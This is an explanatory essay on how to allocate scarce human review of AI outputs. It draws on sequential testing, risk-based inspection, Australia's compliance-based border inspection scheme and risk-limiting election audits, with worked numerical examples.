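# Allocating Scarce Human Review of AI Outputs with Sequential Testing and Risk-Based Inspection

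## The problem of limited human review, and the statistics it borrows

AI systems answer messages, read scans and write code much faster than people can check the results. An organisation that wants people to oversee such a system must therefore choose which outputs they review and decide when they have reviewed enough. Border officers and tax offices faced the same problem before AI, because they cannot open every container or examine every return. For most of a century, statisticians have therefore studied how much a partial check can establish. Much of what they found applies to AI outputs, though some of it rests on assumptions that do not hold for AI systems.

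Suppose a company uses an AI system to answer 10,000 customer messages a day, but its reviewers can check only 200 of the replies, so the other 9,800 are sent unreviewed. The company probably has a number for each reply, such as the system's confidence in it, that can be used to choose the 200. This number is called a triage score. Passing a case from the system to a person is called deferral, or escalation when the case is an action or a judgement.

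### Three questions

The company could ask three questions. The item question is whether a given reply is wrong. The batch question is whether the error rate of today's 10,000 replies is acceptable. The process question is whether the system has become worse since last month, perhaps because a supplier changed the model or customers began asking about a new product.

Which of the three questions 200 reviews a day can answer depends heavily on how the company picks the replies. Suppose 1% of replies are faulty, or 100 a day. If reviewers take the 200 replies with the lowest confidence, they may catch 60 of the 100, which is a good result on the item question. But the 30% error rate they find comes from replies chosen for being doubtful, so it is almost useless for estimating the error rate of the whole day. If they take 200 replies at random, they get an unbiased estimate for the batch but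 catch only two faulty replies on average.

A guarantee for one statistical tool does not automatically extend to another. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) studied systems that combine a predictor, a sequential monitor, a prediction set (a set of answers meant to contain the true one with a stated probability) and a strategy that adapts over time, each with its own standard of optimality. For every ordered pair of these four standards, they constructed a system that meets the first and fails the second. They claim only that meeting one standard is no evidence of meeting another, not that the standards conflict in practice.

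### Wald's test

For the batch question, the company would accept an error rate of 1% but not 5%. The null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it, is that the rate is 1%. A type I error, or false alarm, is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, so the company holds back a good batch. A type II error is keeping the null hypothesis when it is false, so the company releases a bad batch. Quality engineers call the probabilities of these errors the producer's risk (α) and the consumer's risk (β), according to the RAC, a reliability centre of the US Defense Department. In this example, the company allows a 5% probability of each error.

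The ordinary approach is to fix the sample size in advance. The smallest sample that keeps both errors within 5% is 181 replies, and the batch passes if at most four are faulty. The reviewers read all 181, even if the first ten are all faulty.

A sequential test looks at the evidence item by item and may stop as soon as there is enough. The classic one is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* after wartime work on industrial quality control. After each reviewed reply, the reviewer asks how probable that result would be at a 5% error rate and how probable at 1%, and multiplies a running total by the ratio. It is easier to add logarithms:

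- A clean reply adds ln(0.95/0.99), or about −0.041.
- A faulty reply adds ln(0.05/0.01), or about +1.609.
- The test stops in favour of 5% when the sum reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 19, or about 2.944.
- It stops in favour of 1% when the sum falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), or about −2.944.

The reviewer draws another reply as long as the test statistic stays between the boundaries. A run of 72 clean replies from the start ends the test in favour of a fault rate of 1%. One faulty reply cancels 39 clean ones, and two faulty replies among the first eight end the test in favour of 5%.

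By Wald's lemma (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Average sample number*), the average evidence per review times the average number of reviews equals the average total evidence when the test stops. At a true rate of 1%, each reply adds −0.0247 on average. The test stops at −2.944 about 95% of the time and at +2.944 about 5% of the time, so the average total is −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.0247 gives an average of about 107 reviews. At a true rate of 5%, the same calculation gives about 64.

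These textbook figures are somewhat too low because the formula assumes that the sum lands exactly on a boundary. Each faulty reply adds 1.609 to the sum, so when the sum crosses the upper boundary, it usually goes well past it. The third column gives the figures from a full calculation that follows every path the sum can take.

| True error rate | Reviews on average, by Wald's approximation | Reviews on average, full calculation | Fixed-size test |
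|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 113 | 181 |
| 2.5% | 131 | 158 | 181 |
| 5% | 64 | 79 | 181 |

Because of the overshoot, the true chance of a false alarm is about 2.9%, not 5%. In the middle row, where the rate is 2.5%, the evidence drifts neither way, so the test is slow to reach a decision. The average stays under 181 items, but a single run can go on much longer. The lecture notes *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* warn that an SPRT can need more items than a fixed-size test when the true rate lies between the two rates it compares.

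The saving is about 38% if the batch is good and 56% if it is bad, which is in line with theory. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) worked out the saving for an idealised version in which evidence arrives continuously. When the two error probabilities are equal, the saving always lies between 36% and 75%, and it is 51% when both are 5%. The upper end is out of reach in practice, since a 70% saving requires error probabilities of about two in ten million. When the error probabilities are unequal, the guarantee weakens, and the saving can shrink towards zero under whichever hypothesis makes the test take longer. This matters for anyone who would accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss.

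A fair comparison should also let reviewers stop the fixed-size test when they find a fifth faulty reply, because the batch has then failed. If the true fault rate is 5%, this happens after just under 100 replies on average, so a good part of the SPRT's advantage on bad batches comes from not finishing a test whose result is settled. On good batches, stopping the fixed-size test early saves almost nothing, so the SPRT keeps nearly all of its advantage.

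All of this assumes that the reviewers draw replies at random and recognise any faults in them, and that the error rate stays constant during the review.

### Looking more than once

Most people who monitor a system keep a dashboard and run an ordinary test each morning on the data so far, rather than an SPRT. The test yields a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. When the p-value falls below 5%, they call the result "significant", reject the null hypothesis, and act.

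The 5% false alarm rate holds only for a single look at a time chosen in advance. Chance makes the running error rate wander. A run that crosses the line on Tuesday and returns by Thursday would pass a single test on Friday, but someone who looks every day would have stopped and raised the alarm on Tuesday. Each extra look adds a few such false alarms and removes none. For a test at a nominal 5%, *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* puts the chance of a type I error at 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred. The chance approaches 100% as looks continue, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a researcher who keeps looking for long enough as "predestined to make a type-I error".

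Checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data is common, even among people who have been warned against it. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this. Ramdas and colleagues do not think more disapproval will help, and propose measures of evidence that stay valid however often researchers check the data.

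Their main device, the e-process, is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that at most 1% of replies are faulty. Each faulty reply multiplies the gambler's money by 5, and each clean one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence against the claim, and the more money the gambler has, the stronger the evidence.

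Suppose a gambler starts a fair game with £1 and leaves on reaching £20. Gamblers who do this leave with at most £1 on average, so at most one in twenty can ever reach £20 by luck. This is an example of Ville's inequality, from 1939: if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Because this bound covers the whole life of the test, the company can look every morning or after every reply, or pause and resume, and with a threshold of 20 its chance of a false alarm stays within 5%.

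The SPRT uses these same multipliers. Wald's upper boundary was 19 and the gambler's is 20, so the two tests reject the null hypothesis at nearly the same point. But Wald's test requires a stopping rule fixed in advance, and it can end by accepting the null. The e-process works without a fixed stopping rule and never accepts the null, so a gambler who has lost money has only failed to find enough evidence against it.

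A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimation. A separate gambler bets against each possible error rate, and the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached £20 form an interval. This interval usually narrows as reviews accumulate, and with 95% probability every interval in the series contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval provides that guarantee for only one sample size. The confidence sequence is wider than the ordinary interval at any given number of reviews, but the extra width seems worth accepting for a dashboard figure that anyone may check on any day.

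The process question needs one more adjustment, because a long run of good results can delay the detection of a later rise in the rate. Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 random replies over a week in which the true rate is 1%. The log of the gambler's money falls to about −25. If the rate then jumps to 5%, the gambler needs about 670 more reviews to reach £20, whereas a gambler starting fresh would need fewer than 100. The usual remedy in quality control is the cumulative-sum chart, which resets the log ratio to zero whenever it turns negative. The reset gives up the lifetime guarantee, so the chart will eventually raise a false alarm, but its designer controls the average time between false alarms.

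### When the reviewers find nothing

A day's sample from a good system may contain no faulty replies, but this doesn't show that the system makes no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. This gives the rule of three: if n reviews find no errors, the error rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence.

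A day of 200 reviews with no errors therefore puts an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate. The 72 error-free replies that ended Wald's SPRT in favour of 1% give a looser bound of about 4%. These results are consistent because the SPRT only compares 1% with 5%. Its result means that 1% fits the data better than 5% does, not that the error rate is at most 1%.

Random sampling can show that a system is decent, but on any plausible budget it cannot show that disasters are very rare. Certifying that fewer than one reply in 100,000 is dangerous takes about 300,000 reviews with no failures. At 200 reviews a day, that is 1,500 days, or more than four years, by which time the company will surely have replaced the model several times. Even if people read every reply, it would take a month. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 474,000 reviews. Reviewers also miss things,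 and if they notice only half of the dangerous replies, the upper bound they can claim on the failure rate doubles. There is therefore a strong case for spending at least part of the budget on deliberately chosen outputs.

### Choosing which outputs to review

In selective prediction, a model answers when its triage score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without a person, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The company's coverage is 98%. If its triage score sends 60 of the 100 faulty replies to reviewers, 40 remain among the 9,800 that no one reviews, so the selective risk is 0.41%, compared with 1% under random review.

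Chow's rule, an old result, sets the threshold for deferring to a human when every error costs the same and every deferral costs the same. If an error costs £10 and a review costs £1, the system should defer whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. This requires calibrated scores, meaning that replies with a stated 10% chance of error are wrong about 10% of the time. With a fixed budget of 200 reviews, the scores instead need to rank the replies well, because only their order determines which ones are reviewed. Rabanser shows that recalibration cannot fix a bad ranking if it leaves the order unchanged.

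A protocol can also combine the item and batch questions. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes one under which an AI agent would handle about half of its cases, the ones with the best scores, without a clinician. Before allowing this, the protocol checks the agent's accuracy on the top-scoring half of a calibration set of cases with known answers. The lower confidence bound on that accuracy must reach a target, which is 95% for three of the four groups of cases and 90% for the fourth. If a score from a single run of the agent fails, the protocol tries a score based on agreement among five runs. If that fails too, the protocol sensibly defaults to sending every case to a clinician, and the team looks for the cause.

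Selective prediction considers only whether the model is likely to be wrong, not whether a person would do better. If a customer sends an illegible photograph, the model and the reviewer might each misread it 40% of the time, so deferring to the reviewer would waste a review. A review is much more useful for a billing complaint that the model gets wrong 15% of the time and a reviewer 2%. Learning to defer means training a rule that assigns each case to the model or to a person, based on which is likelier to get it right and what each option costs. This requires data on reviewers' mistakes as well as the model's, and organisations are often less keen to collect data on their reviewers.

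Any method that chooses which replies to review also has the problem of selective labels, because the company learns the truth only about the replies that someone reviewed. If the system is confidently wrong about a new returns policy, none of those replies reach a reviewer, the errors go unrecorded, and a triage score retrained on that record will rate such replies as safe. The simplest defence is a random floor, which is a minimum probability of review for every output, whatever its triage score. Drawing 50 of the 200 daily reviews at random from all 10,000 replies gives each at least a 0.5% chance of review. It also takes a quarter of the reviews away from targeted cases, and a manager will notice that loss long before the benefit.

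What remains is that mistakes differ in how much they matter. Risk-based inspection directs effort by the probability of a failure multiplied by its consequence. Take three replies from the same morning, with invented costs:

| Reply | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks a customer for a review | 45% | £1 | £0.45 |
| States the amount of a refund | 10% | £80 | £8 |
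| Says a recalled heater is safe to use | 1% | £20,000 | £200 |

Ranking by uncertainty alone would put the thank-you note first in line for human review. Ranking by expected loss puts it last and puts the reply about the heater first by a wide margin, even though the system's confidence in that reply is 99%.

The expected loss is the most that a review could save. Suppose that checking the heater reply takes twenty minutes and checking the refund takes one. Checking the heater reply is then worth at most £10 a minute, and checking the refund at most £8. If reviewers catch only half of the mistakes about heaters, checking the refund is worth more per minute. The ranking also depends heavily on that 1%, and small probabilities are the hardest to estimate. If the true figure were 0.1%, checking the heater reply would be worth at most £1 a minute. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to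 check about 3,000 similar replies without finding a mistake to show that the rate is that low.

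## Import inspection at the Australian border

Australia used to inspect every consignment of imported plant products for pests and other contamination. For some goods this was a poor use of officers' time. *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (Lane, Arthur and colleagues, 2017) reports that officers inspected 4,623 consignments of cashews over four years and found contamination, of very low severity, in 59, or about one in 78. They found contamination in more than half of kiwi fruit consignments. Since 2013, the agriculture department has inspected some low-risk goods less often when the importer has a clean record.

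Under the Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, officers at first inspect every line (one entry on the import declaration) of goods an importer brings in. Once a set number of lines in a row have passed, software selects later lines at random, each with the same probability. If one fails, the importer returns to full inspection and must qualify again for the lower rate. The required number of passes and the later inspection rate vary by product. For whole dried allspice, the department has required five passes and then inspected 5% of lines. DAFF's *New plant commodities incorporated onto the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* (2026) lists fresh garlic, pomegranate arils and bulgur wheat for addition in August 2026.

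The importer's record does the job of a triage score here, and the 5% is a random floor.

### Dodge's plan

The scheme adapts a plan that Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published in 1943. He wanted a rule for production lines, where items come past one at a time and there are no natural batches to accept or reject. His plan, CSP-1 (for "continuous sampling plan"), has two settings, a clearance number i and a sampling fraction f:

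1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are clean.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
3. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

Inspectors replace each defect they find with a good item, so only the items they skip can be defective. Dodge assumed that every item has the same probability p of being defective, independently of the others. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) define a process in "statistical control" this way in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*.

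The share of items that inspectors check follows from the average length of the two stages. Write q for 1 − p. During full inspection, each attempt at a run of i clean items succeeds with probability qⁱ, so on average (1 − qⁱ)/qⁱ attempts end in a defect before one succeeds. Defects turn up once in every 1/p items, so full inspection lasts u = (1 − qⁱ)/(pqⁱ) items on average. During sampling, inspectors must check 1/p items on average to find a defect, and they check only a fraction f, so this stage lasts v = 1/(fp) items. They check all u items in the first stage and fv in the second. The fraction inspected is therefore

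F = (u + fv)/(u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ).

The outgoing defect rate is p(1 − F). With i = 50 and f = 10%, it behaves like this:

| Incoming defects | Share inspected | Outgoing defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.53% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.16% |
| 6% | 71% | 1.74% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

As the incoming defect rate p rises, the outgoing rate first rises and then falls, because bad goods trigger more inspection. Its peak is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), the highest long-run share of defects that the plan lets through. Here it is about 2.2%, reached when p is near 4%. The limit appeals to inspectors because they can rely on it without knowing p.

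During sampling, each defect has a one in ten chance of inspection, so on average nine get past before inspectors catch one. The defect rate affects the length of the whole cycle but not this average. At a 4% defect rate, a cycle lasts 417 items on average, and nine missed defects in 417 items gives the 2.2%.

The limit depends on the plan's settings. With the allspice settings, i = 5 and f = 5%, CSP-1 has an AOQL of about 24%, which is too high to be reassuring. Little contaminated allspice gets through because allspice is seldom contaminated to begin with, and the plan mainly serves to detect a change in that.

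CSP-1 also returns to full inspection after a single defect. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, calls this the plan's weakest point because the workload keeps jumping up and down. Under CSP-3, which Dodge and Torrey published in 1951, one defect does not always trigger full inspection. When inspectors find a defect during sampling, they check the next four items to catch any sudden collapse in quality. If any of the four is defective, full inspection resumes. If all four are clean, sampling continues, but full inspection resumes if a second defect appears within the next i inspections. Hester and Rossiter (2016), in *Introducing compliance-based inspection protocols to Australia's biosecurity system*, show the border scheme using CSP-3, although the department's 2025 description mentions only the plain return to full inspection.

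### Defects that follow the inspectors

Suppose a supplier knows which stage the inspection has reached, and sends only clean items under full inspection and only defective ones under sampling. After fifty clean items, inspectors switch to sampling. The supplier has then sent ten defective items, on average, by the time inspectors check one. They replace that one, and the other nine get through. So 9 items in every 60 are defective, or 15%, about seven times the AOQL.

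Dodge's limit therefore fails without statistical control, but Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still has a different limit. Hryniewicz gives it as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which for these settings is 0.9/6, or exactly the 15% above. No supplier can push the rate higher, however it times the defects. Each defect sent during sampling has a 10% chance of inspection, so on average the supplier sends ten per cycle and nine escape. Fifty clean items must come before those ten, so a cycle averages at least 60 items, and nine in 60 is 15%.

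This argument depends on choosing items at random. Hryniewicz also accepts checking every tenth item, which is fine for a process in statistical control. But a supplier who noticed the pattern could keep sending nine defective items followed by a clean one, and 90% of the output would be defective.

White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models*, showed how to compute worst cases for a large family of such plans, including CSP-3, by treating Nature as a player who chooses when to submit defects. A supplier who plays this way can exploit the gentler return in CSP-3 by sending clean goods for the four checked items and then submitting defects again, which gets 18 defects through in every 74 items, or 24%.

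Derman and colleagues instead made the response to a defect stricter. In one of their variants, as Hryniewicz describes it, inspectors draw one item at random from each group of ten. If it is defective, they check the rest of that group before returning to full inspection. A supplier can no longer gain by sending unbroken runs of defects, and by Hryniewicz's formula the worst case drops from 15% to 8.4%.

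Hryniewicz notes that critics consider the worst case unrealistic. An importer of peat can hardly decide which bags contain weed seeds, but does choose the supplier, and could switch to a cheaper and dirtier one once officers stop opening everything.

### How importers responded

*What about the incentive properties of biosecurity inspection rules?* (Hester, Rossiter and colleagues, 2017) summarises laboratory experiments on this choice. Students played importers choosing a supplier, software played the regulator, and the researchers varied the inspection rule and the costs. Students who had more information about the rule seemed to choose suppliers with lower biosecurity risk. CSP-1 may have done as well as CSP-3, and the researchers thought real importers might understand CSP-1 better. They also concluded that such rules may support compliance when being inspected or failing inspection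 is costly.

So explaining the rule to importers appears to help, even though a supplier needs the same knowledge to exploit it. Whether the explanation does more good than harm presumably depends on the cost of a failure compared with what the dirtier supplier saves. Tax offices have studied that trade-off more closely, with taxpayers who have stronger reasons to cheat.

The researchers then tested CSP-1 in a field trial. From August 2016 to December 2017, importers of peat and some vegetable seeds could qualify for a 25% inspection rate after passing ten inspections in a row. Rossiter, Mody and colleagues, in *Testing incentive-based drivers for importer compliance*, found that the trial saved far fewer inspections than expected, mostly for mundane reasons. Staff had to look up each importer's status on a dashboard that often didn't work, and some apparently never tried. An initial search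 of the records found over 130 reports of problems with the dashboard or the database of import conditions. Some importers passed ten inspections in a row but never got the lower rate. Others thought the passes counted towards the supplier's record, and importers had no automatic way to see their progress.

Rossiter and colleagues saw little evidence that importers changed their behaviour. This is only weak evidence that incentives don't work, because the trial was short, had no randomised control group, and deliberately used products whose suppliers already managed the risk well. The trial does show how easily a simple rule can go wrong between its design and its use at the border.

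### Inspections saved and contamination missed

The savings from the main scheme are easier to document. Ransom (2017), in *Australian Experience*, reported 11,608 fewer inspections in 2017 across 24 product pathways, which saved importers $1.05 million, or about $90 an inspection. *Inspection efficiency*, an overview from CEBRA, the University of Melbourne's biosecurity research centre, quotes a department official who put the total savings since 2013 at $1.8 million. The official also said there was no loss of assurance, but gave no figure for leakage, the contamination that inspections miss.

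Lane and colleagues cite earlier studies in which CSP-3 had less leakage (missed contamination) than random sampling and needed fewer inspections for each find. This favours CSP-3, but random sampling is a weak baseline, and full inspection would miss less than either.

CSP-3 can beat random sampling only if a bad record predicts bad goods, and it seems to. Lane and colleagues used about 48,300 inspections of fruit imports to test how well one year's record ranked the next year's risks. Their measure is the probability that a contaminated consignment ranks above a clean one, with 0.5 for guessing. Past finds of regulated pests, the ones the department most wants to stop, scored between 0.90 and 0.94. Past paperwork failures alone scored between 0.74 and 0.82, so they also help predict contamination. Much of this accuracy probably comes from stable differences between products, and results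 within single products varied considerably.

Because the department selects goods at random during sampling, it can also estimate how contaminated the unopened goods are. A cycle of CSP-1 ends when an inspection fails, so a failure rate calculated at that point tends to be too high. Decrouez and Robinson derive a correction in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*. For a clearance number of 50 and a true rate of 1%, the correction is about 0.03 percentage points after ten cycles, so the bias matters mainly for importers with short records.

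A bigger problem is that officers miss things. Barnes, Hood and Giannini warn in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk* that design rules that assume perfect detection may fail to reduce risk when detection is imperfect. Suppose 8% of goods are contaminated and officers notice half of the contamination in the goods they inspect. The measured contamination rate is then 4%, so under the formulas above officers inspect 46% of the goods. About 6.2% of the goods still go through contaminated, nearly three times the supposed limit. The outgoing rate is even higher for dirtier goods and no longer has a low peak, because even full inspection misses half the contamination.

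Australian inspectors often check 600 units of a consignment, which gives a 95% chance of finding contamination if 0.5% of units have it. *Adaptive sampling method to monitor low-risk pathways with limited surveillance resources* (Le, Waring and colleagues, 2023) instead bases the sample size on the pathway's history, and aims only to detect a change in the contamination rate, not to catch individual contaminated consignments. The method keeps a running probability distribution for the rate and uses two thresholds. The upper threshold is the highest acceptable rate, and the lower is the rate that the pathway was 95% likely to be below at the start of the period. After each round of sampling, the status is green if the rate is still at least 95% likely to be below the lower threshold, orange if it is at least 95% likely to be below only the upper one, and red otherwise. The method uses the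 smallest sample that would give, on average, a 95% chance of leaving green if the rate had risen above the acceptable level.

In simulations, this method detected rises promptly with fewer samples than an earlier risk-based method, and with fewer than 600 when the history was good enough. It is deliberately sensitive. If 10,000 past inspections found ten contaminated items, a single find in the next 500 is enough to turn the status orange, even though there is a 39% chance of at least one find if the rate is still 0.1%. An orange status is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it often won't mean there is a problem.

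### From consignments to AI outputs

Industry standards have long included plans like these. ISO 2859-1, the main international standard for sampling batches, has a 2026 edition. For continuous streams, an ASTM practice that follows an older US military standard covers CSP-1. Practitioners now propose such plans for the output of AI agents too, but none of the border studies tested one on AI outputs. The case for using them on AI outputs therefore depends on the formulas and on how well their assumptions apply.

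The first difficulty is the return to full inspection. The company with 10,000 replies a day and 200 reviews can sample at most 2% of them, so on average 49 faulty replies go out for each one that reviewers catch. After catching one, reviewers cannot check every reply unless the replies are held. If 10% of replies were faulty, reaching 50 clean ones in a row would take about 1,900 reviews, or nearly ten days. The ASTM practice requires someone to act when full inspection continues too long. For the company, that would mean switching the system off for those questions until somebody has fixed it. Such a plan therefore suits outputs that can wait, or that people can take over, much better than live chat.

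Keeping a separate inspection history for each source also works well for AI review. The border scheme tracks each importer or supplier, and the US agency APHIS has moved from keeping records by commodity and country to keeping them by company. Suppose 90% of an AI system's replies come from workflows with a 0.5% fault rate and 10% from one with an 8% rate. Under a single history with i = 50 and f = 10%, reviewers check 17% of all replies, and 1.03% of replies go out faulty. With a separate history for each group, they check 20%, concentrating on the bad workflow, and the outgoing rate falls to 0.49%. The drawback is that a workflow with only a few outputs a month may never leave full inspection.

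A model update is like a change of supplier. The department recently moved American cherries and stone fruit to supplier-based records, under which a new supplier has to earn its own reduced inspection rate. Similarly, the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one, so each workflow should start again. At a 1% fault rate, each restart takes about 65 reviews, so 20 workflows need about 1,300, or six and a half days of the company's reviewing. With monthly updates, restarts would take up more than a fifth of the review budget. A company might reasonably restart only the workflows where mistakes are expensive, but even that requires the model's supplier to announce updates.

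The independence assumption carries over worst to AI review. Decrouez and Robinson report that a model with independent failures at a constant rate fits border inspection data reasonably well, but AI errors often share a cause. If a system has misread a returns policy, it will probably get every question about that policy wrong, and such questions tend to arrive together.

A clean run is less informative when faults cluster. Suppose 10% of replies are faulty, but replies come in groups of ten that are all correct or all faulty. Fifty clean replies in a row then amount to only five independent results, and the chance of seeing them is 59%, compared with 0.5% if faults were independent. A clearance number should be based on different kinds of question, or at least on replies spread over several days.

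Shared causes also weaken the case for keeping histories entirely separate. If an update introduces the same fault into 20 workflows, and each workflow's reviewers must find it independently by sampling 2% of replies, about 980 faulty replies go out on average before the fault has been found in all 20. If the first find alerted the reviewers of every workflow, the average would be 49. But putting every workflow under full inspection after each isolated mistake would take up nearly all of the reviewers' time, so they need to work out what caused a fault before deciding which other workflows to inspect fully.

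Once reviewers know the cause of a fault, clustering helps them, because the replies most like a faulty one are the most likely to be faulty too. Derman and colleagues had inspectors go back through the group of ten in which they found a defect. A company that keeps a log can search much further back, for every reply about the returns policy since the last update, including those it has already sent.

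## Hand checks of election counts and company accounts

Dodge's plan limits the share of defects over the long run, but election officials want to know whether the machines named the right winner in a single election, before that winner takes office. Many officials now use a risk-limiting audit, in which people draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they read every ballot, and the hand count replaces the machine count.

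The risk limit is the largest permitted chance that an audit confirms a result if that result is wrong. Officials set it in advance, typically between 1% and 10% (Blom, Budurushi and colleagues, 2021, *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections*). With a 5% limit, if the machines named the wrong winner, there is at least a 95% chance that the audit will go on to a full hand count. This does not mean that one confirmed result in twenty is wrong, because that share also depends on how often the machines are wrong. If they got one election in a thousand wrong, at most one in 20,000 would be both wrong and confirmed.

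The null hypothesis here is that the reported winner did not win, so election officials need evidence to let the result stand. The company in the customer-service example started by assuming that its error rate was acceptable, and needed evidence to hold a batch back. The mathematics is the same, but in the election case a lack of evidence leads to more checking.

### Drawing ballots

Suppose the machines report 55% for Alice and 45% for Bob, and the risk limit is 5%. The audit goes like this:

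1. Officials publish the result, along with a list of where all the paper ballots are.
2. They draw a ballot at random and read it.
3. They keep a running total that starts at 1, and multiply it by 1.1 if the ballot is for Alice or by 0.9 if it is for Bob.
4. If the total reaches 20, they confirm the result and stop. Otherwise they draw another ballot.
5. If the total never reaches 20, they end up reading every ballot.

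This method, called BRAVO, is ballot polling with Wald's SPRT. The multipliers, 0.55/0.5 and 0.45/0.5, compare the reported result with a tie. If the election was a tie, each draw is a fair bet, so by Ville's inequality the total has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If Bob won, the chance is lower.

If the report is right, a ballot for Alice adds ln 1.1, or 0.0953, to the log of the total, and one for Bob subtracts 0.1054. The average gain is 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054, or about 0.0050 per ballot. The log has to reach ln 20, about 2.996, so the audit takes about 598 ballots on average. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so a city with 50,000 voters and a country with 50 million both need about 600 ballots, though the city can save a few by not drawing the same ballot twice.

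Unlike Wald's original test, the audit has no lower boundary at which officials declare Bob the winner. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* that changing a result based on a sample is generally illegal, and unwise because it could turn a right result into a wrong one. Officials who don't want to keep sampling can switch to a full hand count, which cannot increase the risk, as Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) note in *RiLACS*.

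BRAVO's weakness is that its multipliers depend on the reported shares. If Alice won with 51% rather than the reported 55%, the total tends to fall, and in a large electorate about five in six audits end in a full hand count that confirms she won. The risk limit still holds, but the county has paid for a lot of unnecessary counting.

### SHANGRLA and ALPHA

*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) turns the audits of many kinds of election into one statistical problem. In a race between Alice and Bob, for example, its framework, SHANGRLA, gives each ballot a score: 1 for a vote for Alice, 0 for a vote for Bob, and ½ for a ballot that is blank or marks both. Alice won if and only if the average score of all the ballots is greater than ½.

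Auditors use different scores for other voting rules. If Alice needs two-thirds of the valid votes, a vote for her scores ¾ and a vote for anyone else scores 0, so the average score is ½ when she has exactly two-thirds. With several candidates, auditors compare the reported winner with each loser separately and stop only when every comparison has passed. They don't need a stricter threshold for running several tests, because if that candidate actually lost to any rival, the comparison with that rival has at most a 5% chance of passing.

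Any valid test of whether an average exceeds ½ can now do the job. The one in *ALPHA* (2022) learns from the ballots that people have already read. For each new ballot with score X, it multiplies the running total by

(X/μ) × (η − μ)/(1 − μ) + (1 − η)/(1 − μ).

Here μ is the average score the unread ballots would have if the election were a tie, and η is the auditors' current guess at those ballots' real average. With μ = 0.5 and η = 0.55, the formula gives 1.1 for a vote for Alice, 0.9 for a vote for Bob and 1 for a blank ballot, so BRAVO is the special case in which the guess never changes.

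Ek, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections*, use a guess that starts at the reported share and moves towards the share in the sample. Suppose the reported 55% has the same weight as 100 ballots, and the first 100 ballots include 51 for Alice. The guess falls to 53%, and in a large electorate the multipliers become 1.06 and 0.94. The audit can then recover if Alice won by less than the machines reported. The guess may use only earlier ballots, because a gambler who saw the next ballot before betting would not be playing a fair game. If the guess follows this rule, a bad guess means checking more ballots but does not raise the risk.

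The other number, μ, matters in small elections. If 1,000 ballots were cast and 60 of the first 100 checked are for Alice, a tie would require only 440 of the remaining 900 to be for her. So μ falls to 0.489, and the next vote for Alice counts for slightly more.

### Comparing ballots with machine records

Some voting systems keep a cast vote record for each ballot, showing how the machine read it. If officials can match each record to its paper ballot, they can check the machine's readings one at a time and need to examine far fewer ballots than they would without the records.

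If the machines report 55% for Alice but she did not win, at least 5% of the records must be wrong. The chance that n random ballots all match their records is then at most 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. This is the rule of three again, with 5% as the error rate to exclude.

| Reported result | Ballot polling, average | Comparison, if every ballot matches |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 149 | 29 |
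| 55% to 45% | 598 | 59 |
| 51% to 49% | about 15,000 | 299 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the work of ballot polling but only doubles the work of a comparison audit. This is because nearly half the ballots in a close race count against the winner in ballot polling, even when the machines are perfect, while nearly every ballot counts in the winner's favour in a comparison audit.

SHANGRLA can also be used for comparison, with a new score for each ballot. When Alice's reported lead is 10% of all ballots, a ballot that matches its record scores 1/1.9, or about 0.526. A ballot that the machine read as a vote for Alice but people read as a vote for Bob scores 0. As before, Alice won if and only if the average score is greater than ½.

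The figure of 59 applies if auditors bet everything on finding no errors, so a single serious one would mean a full hand count. Hall and colleagues consider occasional disagreements between people and machines over hand-marked ballots virtually inevitable, and designed their audits to tolerate some. An auditor who stakes nine-tenths of the money on each draw needs 65 matching ballots instead of 59. Each serious error then requires about 50 more matching ballots but doesn't end the sampling.

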